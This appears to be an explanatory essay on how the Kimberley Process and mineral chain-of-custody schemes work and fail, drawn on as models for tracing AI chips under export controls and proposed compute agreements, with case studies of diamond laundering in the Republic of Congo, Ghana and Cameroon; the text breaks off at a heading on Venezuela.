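# The Kimberley Process and conflict-mineral certification as models for tracing AI chips

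## What do certificates of origin and chain-of-custody records prove, and why propose them for AI chips?

A certificate of origin is a document in which a government, or a body such as a chamber of commerce, states where a shipment comes from. A chain of custody is an unbroken record of who held an item, and where, from production to final use. Buyers and officials rely on such records when they can't learn what they need to know by looking at the goods. For example, a rough diamond from a mine under rebel control can look just like one from a licensed mine nearby. Since 2003 the members of the Kimberley Process, an intergovernmental scheme, have let rough diamonds cross their borders only with a government certificate. In central Africa an industry scheme called ITSCI puts numbered tags on bags of tin, tantalum and tungsten ore so that smelters abroad can avoid ore that finances armed groups.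 Researchers and legislators now propose similar records for AI chips, the high-performance processors that data centres use to train and run AI models.

### One shipment and three claims

A miner in central Africa sells a bag of coltan, an ore of tantalum, to a trader. The trader takes it to an exporter, who ships it to a smelter on another continent. The smelter sells tantalum to a capacitor maker, and the capacitors end up in phones. *The Role of Traceability in Critical Mineral Supply Chains*, a joint study by the International Energy Agency and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, lists the usual documents along the way: a mine-origin certificate, transport papers, export and import records, and factory receipts for processing and assembly.

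The same study calls a product traceable only if someone can establish, with some confidence, its origin, its route, its successive holders and its physical changes. For judging a certification scheme, most of this reduces to three claims: where the item came from, who has held it since, and where it is now.

Claims about origin, custody and location differ in how long they remain valid. A stone's origin never changes, so a true certificate of origin stays true no matter who buys the stone. A custody record needs a new entry for every sale, and one missing or false entry leaves all later entries unsupported. Evidence of location goes out of date almost immediately, because an inspector's count on Monday doesn't show where the goods are on Tuesday.

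Diamond and mineral schemes mainly certify origin, because the harm they address happens near the mine, where armed groups profit from the trade. Once a diamond is set in a ring, its location no longer matters for preventing that harm. These schemes also keep custody records, but mostly to guard against certified material being mixed with or replaced by material from elsewhere.

With AI chips, the main worry is who ends up with them; hardly anyone doubts which factory made them. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. A certificate of origin for those chips would have been accurate throughout, and a custody record naming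 the Malaysian company would have been accurate at first. Only fresh evidence of location or a record of the last hand-over could have shown the diversion (sending a controlled item to a buyer or country other than the one declared).

All three claims leave out a lot. The IEA and OECD point out that a company can trace a mineral to a particular mine and still know nothing about working conditions there. ISO's *Chain of custody* (2020), the international standard on the subject, likewise forbids organisations from using it on its own to support claims about how a product was made. Similarly, an accurate record of a chip's owner and address does not show what the owner computes, or for whom.

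### The four custody models

Stones can stay in separate parcels, but ore, cocoa and palm oil tend to mix as they move, so a custody scheme must specify how much mixing it allows. There are four standard models. Suppose a smelter buys 10 tonnes of ore from approved mine A, 10 tonnes from approved mine B and 20 tonnes from unchecked sources, and ignore the weight lost in smelting.

Under the identity preserved model, the smelter keeps each lot separate and sells 10 tonnes as coming from A and 10 as coming from B. Under the segregated model, it may mix ore from A and B but must keep the unchecked ore out. It then sells 20 tonnes as approved but can't say which mine any given tonne came from. Mass balance lets the smelter process all 40 tonnes together and sell any 20 as approved, because 20 approved tonnes went in. Book and claim separates the claim from the ore. An independent body issues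 20 credits to the approved mines, which sell their ore without any claim, and a manufacturer anywhere can buy the credits and apply them to metal from another source.

| Model | May approved and unchecked ore mix? | Do the records follow the physical goods? | Can the buyer name the mine? | Sold as approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity preserved | No | Yes | Yes | 10 t from A, 10 t from B |
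| Segregated | No, but A and B may mix | Yes | No | 20 t |
| Mass balance | Yes | Yes, as quantities | No | 20 t |
| Book and claim | Yes | No | No | 20 credits |

ISO adds a fifth model, controlled blending, in which the seller knows and declares the proportion of approved material. In this example, the seller would declare 40 tonnes at 50 per cent. Sustainability schemes have long treated something similar as the strictest form of mass balance. The looser forms permit results that would surprise most buyers. *Chain of custody models and definitions* (2016), a reference document from ISEAL, the association of sustainability standards, describes a factory that takes in 160 tonnes of certified and 160 tonnes of other material over four months. The factory labels half its goods as certified every month, including a month in which only a quarter of the material was certified. In another of ISEAL's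 examples, a company balances its quantities across three factories, and the one that never receives any certified material puts the same "33%" label on its goods as the other two. ISEAL notes that auditing becomes harder when companies balance quantities across a site instead of within a single batch, and harder still across a group of sites.

Mass balance is nonetheless popular because it spares companies the cost of separate storage and processing. An IEA and OECD survey of 82 companies found that it was the most common model, according to Altiorem's summary, *Critical minerals traceability for energy and economic security*. Only 30 per cent of the companies had traceability across all their operations.

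According to ISEAL, once a product loses its link to its data, nobody can restore that link. ISO therefore allows a company to use the same chain-of-custody model as its supplier or a weaker one, but never a stronger one. Even a careful smelter, for example, cannot restore a link that a trader lost earlier in the supply chain.

The other is that every model takes the first entry on trust. Say a smuggler brings 5 tonnes to mine A and the manager books it as the mine's own output. The record now shows 15 tonnes from A, the smelter receives 15 tonnes, and the books balance under all four models, the strictest included. This is laundering: giving illicit goods valid papers or tags, so that they enter legal trade as legitimate ones. More careful bookkeeping downstream would not expose it. A plausibility check might, that is, a comparison of the declared quantity with what the mine could physically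 produce. Even that requires knowledge from outside the record, such as the size of the deposit, the number of diggers and the yield of each processing step. (ISEAL's own illustration of the last is that a one-kilogram cocoa pod does not yield a kilogram of cocoa.)

AI chips are easier to trace than minerals because each chip has its own number and is not melted down along the supply chain. A scheme for chips could therefore use the identity preserved model from the start. It would probably have to, because a simple count would not detect that 1,000 controlled chips in a warehouse had been replaced with 1,000 older or broken ones.

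### Paper, tag and item

How reliably a record matches the goods depends on what the evidence is physically attached to. A paper certificate travels with a shipment. It costs little, and the IEA and OECD consider paper the easier option for small-scale miners and places without reliable connections. But the certificate only describes the goods, such as by their weight in carats or kilograms, so anyone who can swap in other goods that fit the description still has a valid document.

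A tag or seal ties the record to a container. Barcodes, QR codes and radio-frequency tags can all be used, at different prices. The IEA and OECD rate QR codes as cheap but less secure and easy to damage. A numbered seal is evidence that a bag is the same one described in the record and, if the seal is intact, that nobody has opened it since it was sealed. The record of what went into the bag still depends on the honesty of whoever closed it. A satellite tracker has a similar weakness, since it reports its own position and the goods may be somewhere else.

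The strongest evidence of origin comes from the item itself. A laboratory can compare natural properties of an ore, such as its isotope ratios, with samples from known mines. This method needs special equipment, and it fails after smelting and concentration, which alter the material. A chip has no natural origin to test for, but its maker can mark it with an identifier. Manufacturers already mark advanced chips with unique numbers that are "relatively hard to remove", according to a 2023 essay on chip regulation in the magazine Asterisk.

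A cryptographic identity is harder to counterfeit than a visible number, which a forger can copy onto another part. The maker stores a secret key inside the chip and keeps the matching public key. To test the chip, a verifier sends it a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and returns. The verifier then checks the signature against the public key. The number is new each time, so a recording of an earlier answer is useless. Hardware of roughly this kind is in commercial use. CNAS cites Google, which uses it to verify remotely that chips in its own data centres remain uncompromised. However, Google has physical control of those data centres. CNAS warns that commercial security hardware generally does not protect against a well-funded attacker who has physical possession of the device, and a smuggler's customer would be in that position.

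A valid signature also does not show who owns the chip or where it is. Ownership has to come from a record that people keep up to date, and location from a separate test, such as timing how long the chip takes to respond. A shared digital ledger does not change this, because it preserves false entries as well as true ones. The IEA and OECD note that blockchain, a type of ledger designed so that no single party can rewrite it, is only as good as the data people enter.

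### From foundry to data centre

The designer of an AI chip is usually an American company such as Nvidia. It has no factory to make the chip, so it orders production from a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. For the most advanced chips, this is mainly TSMC in Taiwan. The finished processors go to server makers, who mount several of them in one machine with memory, cooling and network equipment. Some servers go directly to large customers, and others pass through distributors and resellers, possibly in more than one country. The servers end up in a data centre, whose operator may run AI models itself or rent out the computing power. Asterisk's essay describes the data centre as "almost always a separate company" from the AI developer, so the developer may never own or even see the chips it uses to train a model.

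The chip supply chain has the opposite shape from the mineral supply chain. Ore comes from many small mines and passes through far fewer smelters. IEA and OECD treat smelters and refiners as the natural control point because these few companies handle most of the material. Chips start in very few places (fewer than two dozen plants could make advanced AI chips, according to Asterisk's essay) and then spread to resellers and data centres across the world. A registry could easily list every chip when it is made. Tracking becomes harder with each later sale, when the sellers are smaller and less familiar to the designer.

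The foundry ships chips, but the customer buys them installed in servers. A record that follows only the server's serial number cannot be used to trace a processor once someone removes it and sells it separately, so the record would also have to link each chip to its server and note every repair and replacement.

### Two reasons to trace chips

The immediate reason for tracing AI chips is to enforce national export controls. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it has revised the rules repeatedly since. In 2024, CNAS described exporters checking buyers against the Entity List, a government list of banned organisations, on which a new shell company would not appear. CNAS estimated that setting up a shell company takes hours or days and costs a few thousand dollars, while exposing one can take investigators years. It also argued that the rules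 were broad because officials and exporters had no reliable way of knowing who held a chip after export, so the government had to restrict harmless buyers along with dangerous ones. Tracing would then help catch diversion and let more legitimate sales go ahead. The prospect of more sales is part of its appeal to companies, though it depends on a government loosening its rules in return.

Congress has taken up the Chip Security Act. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the bill would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced processors and notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed.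 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a supporter, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged" to show the country it goes to. This would require evidence of the chip's location, which a tag like those used on ore bags would not provide.

The Standard notes that some Chinese firms rent computing power from data centres abroad instead of buying chips. Even perfect location data would not detect this, because the chips stay with their declared owner at their declared address and every custody entry remains true. A separate bill would give the Commerce Department authority over such rentals.

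The more distant reason for tracing is a possible international agreement to limit AI development. Training the most capable models takes very large numbers of chips, and chips, unlike data or algorithms, are physical objects that inspectors can count. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide system to prevent training runs above an agreed amount of computation. They mention 10^25 arithmetic operations as an example of the initial ceilings regulators discuss. Their traceability measures include a global registry, a chain of custody for chips, identity checks on buyers and location checks after sale. They advocate a pause, but they concede that some of the mechanisms are not ready for use, and they do not assume that the political will already exists.

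An agreement of this kind would require more from the records than export control does. An export-control agency wants to know whether particular chips have reached a forbidden buyer, and each shipment it stops is a gain. The parties to an agreement would need a credible total for every country, including their own, because a hidden stock large enough for one forbidden training run could defeat the agreement's purpose. They would also have to maintain the records for years. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect better algorithms to reduce the computation needed for a given capability, so a batch of chips too small to matter in one year might matter a few years later.

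Export control and an international agreement also differ in who checks the chips. A government enforcing export controls checks chips that have left its territory, and it has a strong motive to find out whether any are missing. Under an international agreement, each state would certify the chips on its own territory, much as each member of the Kimberley Process certifies the diamonds it exports, unless the parties gave the task to an outside inspectorate.

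## How does the Kimberley Process work?

Two civil wars of the 1990s led to the Kimberley Process. In Angola the rebel movement UNITA bought weapons with diamonds from the territory it held, and in Sierra Leone the Revolutionary United Front did the same. In 1998 the UN Security Council banned imports of Angolan diamonds without a certificate of origin from the Angolan government. In March 2000 a UN panel led by the Canadian diplomat Robert Fowler published an account of how UNITA kept selling its diamonds. The Fowler Report named African heads of state who had helped the rebels and criticised lax controls in Antwerp, the centre of the diamond trade. In July 2000 the Security Council put similar restrictions on diamonds from Sierra Leone.

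Smugglers could evade a certificate for one country's diamonds by carrying the stones over a border and exporting them as the neighbour's, so any remedy had to bind the neighbours and the buyers as well. The Kimberley Process dates its beginning to May 2000, when the diamond-producing states of southern Africa met in the South African town of Kimberley. Importing states, the diamond industry and campaign groups joined the talks. That December the UN General Assembly, in resolution 55/56, called for a "simple and workable" international certification scheme. Ministers established the scheme at Interlaken in Switzerland in November 2002, and it took effect on 1 January 2003. According to the UN General Assembly's *The role of diamonds in fuelling conflict* (2025), it now has 60 participants representing 86 countries, with the European Union and its 27 members counting as one.

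The participants in the Kimberley Process agreed on a core document but never signed a treaty. Almost every undertaking in the document contains the word "should" (reprinted in European Commission, *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament*, 2021). The rules bind traders only once a participant has written them into its own law, as the Council of the European Union (2002) did with a regulation for the whole bloc.

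The core document defines conflict diamonds as "rough diamonds used by rebel movements or their allies to finance ...". It also refers to the relevant Security Council resolutions, insofar as they remain in effect, and to resolution 55/56. This narrow definition excludes polished stones and stones that government soldiers take from diggers by force. Participants have argued for years over whether to widen it, and IDEX Online's *WDC Chief* reported that they had still not widened it when their annual meeting opened in New Delhi on 30 November 2026.

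### One parcel from the mine to the first buyer

A 1,000-carat parcel of rough diamonds might travel from river diggings in Sierra Leone to a dealer in Antwerp. It would weigh 200 grams and fit in a coat pocket.

Before Sierra Leone exports any diamonds, it should have a system of internal controls "designed to eliminate the presence of conflict diamonds" from its shipments. Each government designs its own system. The core document recommends licensing every mine and every small-scale digger, registering buyers and exporters, requiring them to record their trades daily and keep the records for five years, and routing cash purchases through banks. An official could use these records to trace the 1,000 carats from the exporter through a local buyer to a licensed digger. But because these measures are only recommended, a government that adopts few of them can still issue a certificate that looks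 just as good abroad.

The exporter takes the stones to the government's exporting authority, which may ask for a declaration that they are not conflict diamonds. The stones go into a tamper-resistant container, and the authority validates a forgery-resistant certificate to accompany them. Every certificate must show:

- a unique number with the country's two-letter code, the issuing authority, and the dates of issue and expiry;
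- the exporter and the importer;
- the number of parcels, their weight in carats, their value in US dollars and their customs code;
- the country of origin, if all the stones in a parcel come from the same country.

The certificate also carries a fixed statement that the diamonds "have been handled in accordance with the provisions" of the scheme. This claim is narrower than most buyers would suppose, because it concerns procedure, and its worth depends on the controls where the diamonds are mined. The required entries do not describe individual stones. Exporters may add details of quality, but the core document defines a parcel as diamonds packed together and "not individualised", so officials check a quantity and a price.

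If the parcel changes planes in a third country, officials there do not have to ask for the certificate, as long as the container leaves unopened. In Belgium, all rough diamonds must pass through the Diamond Office in Antwerp. Its officials must demand a validated certificate, keep the original accessible for at least three years, and promptly confirm receipt to Sierra Leone, citing the certificate number, the number of parcels, the weight, and the importer and exporter. Sierra Leone's officials can then check whether the weight matches what they recorded. A confirmation citing a certificate number they never issued would reveal a forgery.

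The core document recommends, but does not require, that importing officials open the container and compare the stones with the certificate, and that the exporting authority email the details ahead of the shipment. A receiving office could therefore fulfil its basic duties by looking only at the paperwork and the seal.

Governments can also look for irregularities in their combined figures. Each participant should publish its exports and imports every quarter, by weight, value and customs code, along with the number of certificates, and its production every half-year. Analysts can then make two comparisons. One sets Sierra Leone's recorded exports to the European Union beside the European Union's recorded imports from Sierra Leone. Small gaps are normal, since some parcels are in the air when a quarter ends and two valuers seldom agree exactly, but a large gap suggests lost parcels, forged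 certificates or false entries. The other comparison is a plausibility check on a single country:

exports ≤ production + imports + stocks from earlier periods

A country that breaks this rule has exported diamonds that it can't account for. The two comparisons catch different frauds. If a smuggler gets foreign stones into the parcel before Sierra Leone certifies it, the exporter and importer both record the same 1,000 carats, so their figures match. Only the production check could expose the smuggling, but the government that issues the certificates also supplies the production figure, and its officials can inflate it.

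### What happens after the first import

The Antwerp dealer rarely resells the parcel intact, because cutters want stones of a particular size, shape, colour and quality. Dealers sort the stones they buy into new parcels, so some of the 1,000 carats may end up with stones from Botswana and Canada. The core document calls a parcel with diamonds from two or more countries a "parcel of mixed origin" and does not require a country of origin to be stated for it.

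Suppose the dealer sells a mixed parcel to a workshop in India. A European Union authority issues a new certificate, and Indian officials see the Union as the "country of provenance", the last participant the stones came from. The certificate doesn't show that some of the stones originally came from Sierra Leone. The Indian officials rely on European officials to have admitted only certified stones, and the European officials relied on the authorities in each producing country.

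The Kimberley Process uses the segregated custody model, which allows certified stones from different countries to be mixed. Even before mixing, the certificate names only the country, not the mine. This arrangement suits the trade but makes later corrections difficult. If investigators find out in June that a producing country certified smuggled stones in January, certificates for mixed parcels won't help them find those stones. They would have to go through the dealers' own purchase records, if the dealers kept them.

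Mixing also makes the statistics less informative. Participants should report trade by origin "wherever possible", but it often isn't possible for mixed parcels. Export figures count the same stone each time it crosses a border, so total world exports are a poor measure of how much was mined. For a trading centre with no mines, analysts can only compare imports with exports, allowing for stocks and for stones cut locally.

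Kimberley Process certificates cover only rough diamonds, which the core document defines as unworked or "simply sawn, cleaved or bruted" (bruting is the first rounding of a stone by rubbing it against another diamond). Once a workshop has worked a stone further, it falls under another customs code and needs no certificate. India does more than 90 per cent of the world's cutting and polishing, and in 2025 it imported about 106 million carats of rough diamonds, worth around $11 billion, according to IANS's *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026).

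There are practical reasons to stop at rough stones. Controlling them already covers the part of the trade where armed groups profit, and a cut stone no longer matches the only description on the certificate. A workshop may saw one stone into two and grind away much of the weight, so nobody can match the carats that went in with those that came out except as a rough average. Extending government certificates to polished stones would have meant checking every ring and loose gem that crosses a border. But a smuggler who can get a stone cut no longer needs a certificate for it.

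An industry promise covers the rest of the journey. The World Diamond Council, a trade body founded in 2000, launched its System of Warranties in 2002 (The Indian Express, *What are ‘blood diamonds’ and why does the Kimberley Process matter?*, 2026). Each seller of rough stones, polished stones or diamond jewellery states on the invoice that the diamonds come from legitimate sources, based on the seller's own knowledge or a supplier's written guarantee. Under the core document, independent auditors are to check individual companies and the industry is to set penalties, but the system is voluntary. An auditor can use the invoices to confirm that a jeweller holds a warranty for every purchase, but not that the first seller in the chain told the truth.

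A warranty also doesn't guarantee that a sale is legal. The Responsible Jewellery Council's *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme and WDC SoW* warns companies that a sale complying with the scheme may still be illegal if one of the parties is under national or international sanctions.

### Trade only among participants

Governments' main incentive to follow these rules is the scheme's restriction on trade with outsiders. Participants should ensure that no rough diamonds are imported from, or exported to, a country outside the scheme. A producer that stays out can't lawfully sell to any participant, and a cutting centre that stays out can't lawfully buy from one.

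The threat of exclusion works because the participants make up nearly the whole market. *Congo Suspended From World* (Balint-Kurti, 2004), an Associated Press report, put the membership at 45 countries with 98 per cent of the world's diamond trade, including Belgium, the main trading centre, and the United States, which bought two-thirds of the world's diamonds. Almost every producer therefore had a reason to join. Membership is open to any state "willing and able" to meet the requirements, so an excluded country can rejoin by changing its conduct.

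Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must normally offer all their trading partners the same conditions, so they can't refuse goods from one country that they accept from another, according to JCK, an American jewellery trade magazine. Kimberley participants do refuse rough diamonds on this basis, so they asked the WTO for a waiver, a temporary permission to depart from its rules, and have had to renew it.

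In July 2018, WTO members extended the waiver to the end of 2024, according to a WTO list of waivers (2020). The General Council was due to decide on a request for another extension in December 2024, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Statements of Canada* (2024). The United Kingdom still cited the 2018 waiver when it notified its diamond rules in September 2026, according to the WTO's *Royaume-Uni #6487 (v.4)* (2026). This shows that the UK government was still applying the restriction and using the waiver to justify it, but it doesn't prove that the waiver is still in force.

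### Who checks the participants?

The participants check one another. Each submits an annual report on how it applies the rules, and the UN General Assembly describes these reports as the main regular source of information on how the scheme operates. The drawback is that each government is reporting on its own officials. The Assembly has also had to call for "consistent and substantive" reports.

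The Kimberley Process began without systematic monitoring, as Global Witness, a London campaign group that investigates the links between natural resources and conflict, pointed out in *Kimberley Process Gets Some Teeth*. In October 2003 the participants adopted a voluntary system of peer review, in which a team from other participants, with members from industry and civil society, visits a country to examine its controls. Participants can also send a review mission where there are "credible indications of significant non-compliance". Both kinds of visit require the host's invitation or consent, and for a mission the host must also agree to the team's size, members and terms of reference.

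The team reports to the chair and to the country concerned within three weeks of finishing. The report and any reply from the country then go on a closed part of the scheme's website, and everyone involved should keep the matter strictly confidential. Confidentiality probably makes governments more willing to admit visitors, but it also means that a jeweller, or a bank that finances dealers, may not hear of a problem until the participants act on it.

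The plenary, the annual meeting of all participants, elects a chair for one year. The post rotates among governments and comes with no inspectors. For most of its life the scheme also had no permanent staff; the Kimberley Process' *Find answers to the big challenges we face* explained that it was not, strictly speaking, an international organisation. The 2022 plenary decided to set up a secretariat in Gaborone, Botswana, which depends on voluntary contributions. In 2024 the participants elected no vice-chair to take over, so the UAE stayed on through 2025 as "Custodian Chair", according to its mission to the UN. India took over in 2026.

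Decisions need consensus. If the participants can't reach it, the chair holds consultations, and the core document doesn't provide for a vote if those fail. One determined government can therefore block a change to the rules. The 2024 plenary ended without agreement even on a closing communiqué.

### The Republic of Congo, 2004

The Kimberley Process faced its first serious test within eighteen months. The Republic of Congo had few diamonds of its own, but it lies across the Congo River from the Democratic Republic of Congo, a major diamond producer then emerging from war. It was still able to join in 2003 because, as Global Witness explained, applicants only had to show that they had passed suitable regulations. Nobody assessed whether officials enforced them.

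Other countries accepted its certificates. From April 2003 to May 2004 the country declared diamond exports of $53.8 million, according to an Associated Press report in the Sun Journal, and most shipments went through Switzerland or the United Arab Emirates. Swiss officials said they had raised concerns with the Kimberley Process but could not refuse diamonds that came with correct certificates.

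The country was caught because its diamond exports far exceeded its production. A review mission under Abbey Chikane, chairman of the South African Diamond Board, visited from 31 May to 4 June 2004 with the government's consent. Africa Confidential's *Caught out* put the country's output at about 50,000 carats a year and its exports at four to five million. The mission's confidential findings, which reached Balint-Kurti, put exports at 5.2 million carats a year, roughly 100 times the estimated production. The country had reported no imports that could explain the difference, and the mission concluded that smugglers had brought in virtually all the stones from surrounding countries.

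Exporters had also declared gem-quality stones in Switzerland at oddly low prices, averaging 98 US cents a carat against a world market average of $75.90. Rough diamonds vary enormously in value, but quality alone could hardly explain a gap of more than seventy to one. The investigators suspected that officials were evading taxes and hiding revenue.

On 9 July, five weeks after the mission ended, the Canadian chair, Tim Martin, announced that the Republic of Congo had been removed from the scheme. Louis-Marie Djama, a mining ministry official, told Balint-Kurti that he couldn't see what conflict diamonds could enter his country, and he accused other participants, especially the neighbouring Democratic Republic of Congo, of conspiring against it. The government had insisted to the mission that all its exports came from domestic mines, but it offered no production figures to make this believable.

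Reports at the time called the measure a suspension, a removal or an expulsion, but the core document contains no procedure for any of these. Martin issued a new list of participants without the Republic of Congo. The European Commission then removed the country from the corresponding list in European law, after which the Diamond Office in Antwerp no longer accepted Congolese certificates. Although the chair had no power to seize diamonds, each participant's customs service could refuse those from the Republic of Congo. The British minister who answered for the decision supported it and said the government would consider any Congolese request for technical help (Hansard 2004).

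The Republic of Congo is the clearest case of the scheme's leverage working, but it was also easy to prove, because the country mined almost no diamonds while exporting millions of carats, and it let the mission in. If the same 5 million carats had passed through a country that mined 20 million, they would have raised its apparent output by a quarter, which its government could have attributed to a good season or a new deposit. The certificates had not exposed the problem in more than a year. Participants acted because they compared exports with production and then sent a mission to investigate.

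Exclusion didn't stop the trade completely. Lebanon had also dropped out of the scheme in 2004, for failing to pass the necessary law, and Global Witness (2005) found in Lebanese customs data that Lebanon had imported $156 million worth of rough diamonds from the Republic of Congo. Trade between two countries outside the scheme is legal, but both wanted to rejoin. The Republic of Congo tightened its controls, and Diamond World's *Republic of Congo readmitted into KP* reported that the participants took it back after a meeting in Brussels.

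## How have smuggled diamonds obtained valid certificates?

Smugglers face less risk in a country with productive mines than they did in the Republic of Congo, because they can pass foreign stones off as local production. They have also sent stones through trading centres that mix parcels from many countries, and some have forged certificates.

### Côte d'Ivoire's diamonds in Ghana

In the mid-2000s rebels held the north of Côte d'Ivoire, including its diamond fields, and in December 2005 the UN Security Council banned exports of Ivorian rough diamonds. Kovanda, a Kimberley Process official, told Reuters that stones from the north had "no chance" of getting an Ivorian certificate, and that traffickers therefore took them to neighbouring countries, including Ghana (*Ghana faces diamond export ban*, 2006).

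The UN Group of Experts on Côte d'Ivoire concluded in its *Report of the Group of Experts* (2006) that Ivorian diamonds were passing through Ghana and Mali before they reached international markets. Ghana mined its own diamonds and belonged to the Kimberley Process, so stones smuggled there could get a certificate on the spot. Mali was outside the scheme, as IDEX Online noted, so stones taken there still needed a certificate from a participating country. No official had weighed the smuggled stones, but the UN experts estimated the rebels' diamond sales at $9 million to $23 million, according to IDEX Online. Campaign groups cited by GhanaWeb (2006) estimated the trade at up to 200,000 carats a year, worth $23 million, with most of it going to Ghana.

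Ghanaian authorities issued genuine certificates for smuggled diamonds. Such a certificate could state the exporter, weight and value correctly and be false only about the country of origin. The officials who signed it may not have known the origin was false, because they relied on what local buyers told them.

A Kimberley Process delegation had noticed weak controls in Ghana in late 2005, according to a US embassy cable published by Scoop, but it was the UN experts who documented the Ivorian stones. In the Mail & Guardian's *Diamonds go underground* (2006), Global Witness and Partnership Africa Canada, a Canadian campaign group, complained that the scheme itself had failed to identify the problem and said that weak controls in one place could "make a mockery of the entire system".

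The participants responded within weeks. The Kimberley Process' *Final Communiqué* (2006), from that November's plenary, set out a plan to help Ghana strengthen its controls. A review mission would follow after three months, and Ghana could lose its status if it failed. Ghana began taking digital photographs of diamonds, which experts can compare with stones from known deposits. A later review used such photographs and found no evidence of systemic violations, officials told MyJoyOnline. The 2007 plenary then praised Ghana for licensing miners, monitoring exports and producing accurate output figures. Its communiqué mentioned only earlier weaknesses that "could have allowed" Ivorian diamonds through. Because the clean review came after Ghana had started to reform, it doesn't show how many Ivorian stones the country had certified before.

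In a second *Report of the Group of Experts* (2006), published in December, the UN investigators found that diamonds were still being smuggled out of Côte d'Ivoire, especially to Mali. One important dealer had an Ivorian passport and a Malian identity card with different names and birth dates. The investigators also criticised Dubai for releasing a suspect package of "Ghanaian" diamonds to its importer without a proper inquiry. The UN Group of Experts on Côte d'Ivoire (2014) later reported that diamonds were still paying for the military capacity of former rebel commanders, and that the Ivorian authorities had made no progress against smuggling. The Security Council nevertheless lifted the embargo in April 2014.

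### Central African diamonds in Cameroon

In March 2013 a coalition of rebel groups called Séléka overthrew the government of the Central African Republic, and in May the Kimberley Process suspended the country. Africa Confidential's *Diamonds fund rebels* puts the country's 2012 diamond exports at 371,000 carats, worth $62.1 million, about half of its total exports.

The UN Panel of Experts (2014) that monitored sanctions on the Central African Republic estimated that, by October 2014, the suspension had added about 140,000 carats, worth $24 million, to what smugglers were already taking out. The panel started from official exports in the first half of 2013. It then allowed for a slowdown in mining, which the authorities put at 35 to 40 per cent, and for the stones that two licensed companies were still legally buying and storing in Bangui. The panel considered the 2013 exports rather low,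 so its estimate is probably cautious.

Much of the smuggled production went west to Cameroon, which joined the Kimberley Process in 2012. For *From Conflict to Illicit*, a Partnership Africa Canada report, Obale (2016) followed the route and interviewed more than 40 people along it. At the village of Bombe Bakari, where a river marks the border, diggers from the Central African side paddled across in canoes every Thursday and sold diamonds at the market. One of their customers managed a small Cameroonian mine and resold diamonds to a buying house in Kentzou. Neither he nor his workers had heard of the Kimberley Process.

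Licensed traders also supplied the buying houses. One told Obale that he bought from Central African refugees and sometimes travelled to Bangui for stones, although Cameroonian law forbids traders to import diamonds. When he sold the stones, he filled in a purchase receipt with his name, his licence number, and their weight, value and origin. The buying house asked for no proof of origin beyond his own declaration, and from then on the stones counted as Cameroonian. The exporter sent the receipts to the capital, Yaoundé, where officials checked them, valued the parcel and issued a certificate.

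A certificate obtained this way was genuine and matched the receipts. Its one false entry came from a trader at the border, and everyone after him could honestly say that the papers were in order. The local manager of GEMS Africa, the largest buying house in the region, denied that his company took part in the illicit trade, but told Obale that he bought from anyone with a valid slip, had no duty to ask for more, and did not know where the traders found their diamonds.

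Cameroon's rules provided for checks at the mines, but fewer than one in ten of the country's diggers had registered, and four officials had to cover the border district's 15,884 square kilometres, about half the area of Belgium. Obale also accused one of the scheme's local officials of helping smugglers to obtain papers, which the official denied. In June 2014 the authorities confiscated 23.78 carats of diamonds they suspected were Central African, but the owner had presented them for certification without any custody documents. A 2015 UN report did not directly implicate the Cameroonian authorities in the trade, according to Farm Radio's *Cameroon* (2015).

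Most smugglers seem to have avoided Cameroonian certificates because Cameroon taxed diamond exports at 24.5 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent in other African countries. Obale concluded that most of the smuggled diamonds crossed Cameroon undeclared and entered the legal trade elsewhere, possibly through the Democratic Republic of Congo or Côte d'Ivoire. Smugglers could therefore get a certificate in whichever participating country it cost least.

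### A plausibility check on both sides of the border

The Central African Republic legally exported 11,526 carats of diamonds in 2018, according to LandLinks, a land-rights website run by the US development agency. The US Geological Survey had estimated the country's production at 330,000 carats the year before. If output stayed about the same, some 318,000 carats were not legally exported.

The embargo explains only part of this gap. By 2017 the participants had again allowed exports from five zones in the southwest, which produced an estimated 164,000 carats that year. Legal exports came to about 7 per cent of that, so the great majority of stones that could have left with a Central African certificate left without one or were not exported.

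If many of these stones had received Cameroonian certificates, Cameroon's exports should have exceeded its production. Obale gives the production figures that Cameroon submitted to the Kimberley Process:

| Period | Reported production (carats) |
|---|---|
| July–December 2012 | 798.51 |
| 2013 | 2,721.94 |
| 2014 | 3,718.16 |
| 2015 | 2,244.61 |
| Total | 9,483.22 |

From January 2013 to March 2016, Cameroon exported 7,974.46 carats. Applying the rule that exports should not exceed production plus imports plus earlier stocks:

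7,974 ≤ 9,483

Cameroon passes with about 1,500 carats to spare, even without counting imports or anything mined in early 2016. One reason is that most Central African stones were never recorded there. The other is that the national office based its "production" figures on purchases by licensed buying houses instead of mine output. Traders held stones back to sell later, so the output that local officials reported did not match exports, and the officials stopped reporting it to avoid the inconsistency. In practice, Obale found, the national office was reporting its export records as production.

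This made the check useless. Suppose Cameroon mined 3,000 carats in a year and buying houses bought another 50,000 from across the border. With accurate production figures, exports of 53,000 carats would exceed output by 50,000, and any analyst could see the gap. But if officials count purchases as production, they report 53,000 carats for both production and exports, and the figures match without anyone in the statistics office having to lie. A government that wanted to hide laundering could get the same result by crediting its own mines with stones they never produced.

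An analyst would then have to ask whether the mines could have produced 53,000 carats. Counting the workforce doesn't help much. Obale cites an estimate of 30,000 to 50,000 diggers in Cameroon, so each would have found between one and two carats a year. That is not absurd, and it is more believable than the tenth of a carat or less implied by the official figures. Somebody would need to survey the deposits and visit the sites to refute an inflated figure, and Obale recommended that Cameroon do both.

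### Venezuela

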